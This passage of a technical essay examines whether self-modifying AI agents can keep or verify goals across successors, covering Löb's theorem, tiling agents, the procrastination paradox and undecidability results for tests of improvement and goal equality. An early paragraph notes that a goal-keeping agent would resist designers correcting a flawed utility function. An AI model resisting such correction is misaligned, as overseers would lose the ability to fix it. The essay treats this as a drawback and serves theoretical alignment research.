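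The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its utility function and its beliefs about the world do not depend on the modifications. The last assumption excludes the pure form when the successor is the agent's own later self, because G* is about which goal that later self has. The theorem therefore supports the rival account but does not show that an agent with G* would keep G*.

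A realistic agent doesn't necessarily keep its utility function either. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to following that policy. If a list of instructions were the best one for eradicating malaria, a successor that cared only about following it would be just as good as one that cared about malaria. An agent with G* would have to reject the instruction-following successor.

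Keeping a goal has drawbacks too. If the designers made a mistake in the first utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

### Löb's theorem

The realistic agent in the model knows what a modification will do. A real agent can't predict every action of a successor more capable than itself, so it has to rely on some general property of the successor, such as acting only when it has a proof that the action is good. The original agent then needs to know that what the successor proves is true.

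Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. M. H. Löb showed in a 1955 paper that T proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those sentences φ that T already proves.

To see why, suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The technique behind self-describing programs also gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". We can now reason as follows:

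1. If T proves S, then T also proves "if T proves S, then φ", because T proves that the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
3. So if T proves S, then T proves φ.
4. By our supposition, if T proves φ, then φ. So if T proves S, then φ.
5. All this reasoning can take place within T. So T proves "if T proves S, then φ", and therefore proves S.
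6. Since T proves S, it also proves that it does so. With step 4, it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then "if T proves φ, then φ" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. They found that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the obstacle for a simple agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested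 action only if it comes with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

Suppose this agent is considering whether to build a successor of the same kind, which will check its proofs in a theory T′. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove the following in T:

1. The value of building the successor is the expected value of what the successor will do after its next observation.
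2. If the successor always took its fallback action, building it would be at least as good as the first agent's own fallback.
3. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
5. So the successor always does at least as well as its fallback, and building it is at least as good as not building it.

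The first two lines are assumptions about the environment, and the agent can establish the third by reading the successor's code. If T′ is T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove the fourth line for every possible action only if T also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. For an agent whose fallback is to do nothing, T would have to prove that spreading malaria is at least as good as doing nothing. A theory like ZFC presumably proves no such thing, so if T is such a theory, the agent can't prove the fourth line and can't justify even an obviously safe successor.

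Adding the fourth line to T as an axiom would make the resulting theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how the reasoning goes wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting is fine. The agent reasons this way every time and never presses the button.

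The value of waiting is the value of the next agent's choice, so the example again gives V = V′, the equation for β = 1, which doesn't determine any values. An endless line of waiting agents can consistently assign itself the value 1, even though no agent ever presses the button. If a press lost 10 per cent of its value with each delay, waiting would satisfy V = 0.9V′, and the only bounded solution for a line that always waits would be 0. Discounting would remove this argument for waiting, but a theory that asserts its own soundness would still be inconsistent.

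An agent that uses ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that keeps it from trusting its successors therefore also keeps it from procrastinating, and any remedy must still prevent procrastination.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T_0 be ZFC, and let T_(n+1) be T_n plus axioms stating that whatever T_n proves is true. An agent that uses T_7 can then approve a successor that uses T_6, which can approve one that uses T_5, and so on. The seventh successor uses T_0 and can't approve another this way. Starting with T_1000 only postpones this. Every agent also has a weaker theory than its maker, which is a drawback if successors are meant to be more capable.

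Fallenstein found a better sequence, in which T_n proves that certain theorems of T_(n+1) are true. The index now goes up, so the sequence never has to end, and every theory in it proves only true sentences. However, this works only for theorems stating that some checkable condition holds at every time. "Malaria never returns after 2041" has this form if we can check each year, but "malaria will be gone one day" and "somebody will press the button" don't. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to put comparisons of total discounted reward into this form, provided that the rewards and discount factors are fractions that a program can compute. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that certain networks of causes and effects satisfy the assumptions about the environment that such arguments need.

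The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better, can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback of staying the same. Since it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, it can't rule out that its present version will one day take the best possible action by luck, after using a contradiction to "prove" that the action is good.

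Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so agents that rely on probabilities might avoid the problem. But one probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the problem turned out to have almost the same procrastination paradox.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives positive results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which means roughly that they do what they would have wanted to commit to before making their present observation. The easiest result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart without it that leads to the same outward behaviour, so if utility depends only on that behaviour, the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modifying policy. But this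 agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

In a more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time and knows only the rule by which it will choose later. Demski and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that this agent doesn't prefer to modify itself either. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also expect as much value from its best later action as it would if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call the results sketches. The theorems are about an agent's trust in its own later decisions, so they don't yet give it a way to assess a successor with a new design.

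### Does G* inherit the obstacle?

Whether an agent can check that its successor has the same goal depends on what "can figure out how to achieve G*" requires. The program with the parts GOAL and PLANNER checks its successor by comparing texts and applying a fixed building test. Both checks are finite calculations, and T can prove the result of any finite calculation, so the program doesn't have to assume that T is sound and avoids the obstacle. But a successor that passes both checks may still fail to build a suitable successor of its own.

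Suppose G* requires that the successor actually produce an agent that meets G*, and that the successor builds only agents it can prove meet G*. To approve the successor, its maker has to prove in T that if T proves a design meets G*, then the design does meet G*. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for designs that it can already prove meet G*. The maker could therefore approve a successor that will build a particular agent the maker has already checked, but not one that will invent a new design. So the obstacle also applies to G* on this reading.

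Löb's theorem has a more surprising consequence if we define the pure goal in terms of proof. Suppose an agent counts as pursuing the goal if and only if T proves that its target does. For agent a, which is its own target, "a counts" is then equivalent to "T proves that a counts". So T proves that if T proves that a counts, then a counts. By Löb's theorem, T proves that a counts. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. He showed that they are provable and therefore true. The sentence "This sentence is true", by contrast, could be either true or false.

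The same argument shows that agents b and c, which target each other, both count. Agent e has no target, so T doesn't prove that e counts, and so d doesn't count either. T can't prove that d doesn't count, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The definition gives exactly one answer, which agrees with the greatest reading.

However, the proof that a counts uses no facts about what a does. The same proof would work for any machine we describe as its own target, so it isn't evidence that the machine can build anything. In the mixed form, a counts only if T also proves that a can achieve the ordinary goal I, and Löb's theorem can't supply that proof.

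### Tests that always give an answer

Since proof is so demanding, an agent might use a test instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that compare a present agent with a proposed successor and always stop with a yes or no. It assumes that each agent has a true score that depends only on what the agent outputs for each input, though we may be unable to compute it. Its main theorem is that no such test accepts every successor that scores higher than the present agent and rejects all others. This holds for any such score, as long as one agent can score higher than another.

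The proof uses the recursion theorem. For any test, there is a successor whose behaviour depends on the test's verdict on it in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed present agent the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also prove a second theorem about programs that search through a list of proposed successors. No such program can always stop, always return a better successor when the list contains one, and never return one that isn't better, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

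Randomness doesn't help. If a test used coin flips, always stopped and was wrong with a probability of at most 1/3, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips and give the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect test, which is impossible. The theorems don't apply to human reviewers, because people aren't programs.

A test can easily avoid accepting bad successors by rejecting every successor. A more useful test accepts only successors that are proven to be improvements. But Moser and colleagues show that even for a simple score, which is 1 if an agent stops with the right output and 0 otherwise, every test of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. A program can list all the improvements that are provable in a given theory, but no program can list all the real ones, because it would have to recognise every current agent that never stops.

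The full guarantee holds again if we limit the running time of the agents and the number of proposals, and count only what happens within those limits. The test can then run everything. A successor that tried to compute the test's result for itself would run out of time, so the self-referential construction no longer works. Moser and colleagues have also written these three theorems in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

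The limits create a different problem over many generations. In an example based on a proof by Moser and colleagues, agents face ten tasks with a time limit. The first agent can do all ten, but too slowly, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each new version scores higher on the test because it does one more task in time, but it can no longer do one of the others at all. After five new versions, the test score has risen from 0 to 5 while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

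### From "better" to "has the same goal"

If having a goal depended only on an agent's behaviour, the impossibility theorem would apply here too. Some programs would have the maker's goal and others wouldn't, so for any test that always gives a result, we could again use the recursion theorem to construct a successor that the test misclassifies.

But behaviour alone may not determine the goal. Suppose one machine plays chess to win, and another aims only to follow a list of instructions that happens to prescribe the same moves. Their goals differ, but no test of their moves could tell them apart, even if it ran for ever. So a limit on running time, which restored the guarantee for "better", doesn't restore it here. To compare the goals, we have to find the part of each machine that scores outcomes.

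Suppose we have found those parts and know that both always give an answer. Lu's result on pairs of programs shows that there is no general method for working out which outcomes we must test to be sure that the two parts agree on every outcome.

Lu also proves a positive result for cases where we know the form of the rule in advance. In a simple version, outcomes have three yes-or-no features, and a goal approves of an outcome if an odd number of the features it counts are present. One goal counts features 1 and 2, and another counts only feature 3. They agree about every outcome with exactly two features, so testing those three outcomes wouldn't distinguish them. But they disagree about an outcome with feature 1 alone. Testing the three outcomes that have one feature each is enough to distinguish any two goals of this form.

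A line of agents could therefore agree on a limited language for goals, in which a few well-chosen questions are enough to identify any goal. The agents could change in every other way. They would have to give up goals that the language can't express. They would also need a separate reason to believe that a successor's goal is in the language, since its answers to the test questions can't prove that.

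Unlike checking for improvement, checking for the same goal can prevent drift on a fixed list of questions. If every agent answers those questions exactly as its maker did, the thousandth agent answers them as the first did. The agreement has to be exact, since small differences could add up as before. Answers to other questions may still change completely.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic and concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He derives this from Rice's theorem, but the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and we may still be able to prove something about a particular one. For example, a system might rewrite everything except a filter that blocks one kind of output. We could prove that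 it never produces that output, even if its behaviour keeps changing forever.

For the pure form, it is also unclear what the right answers to the test questions are. The maker would describe possible successors and ask which have G*, but that is what it is trying to find out about its own successor. It can only use its own answers as the standard. If the successor gives the same answers, the maker learns that they agree about those designs, but not that either is right.
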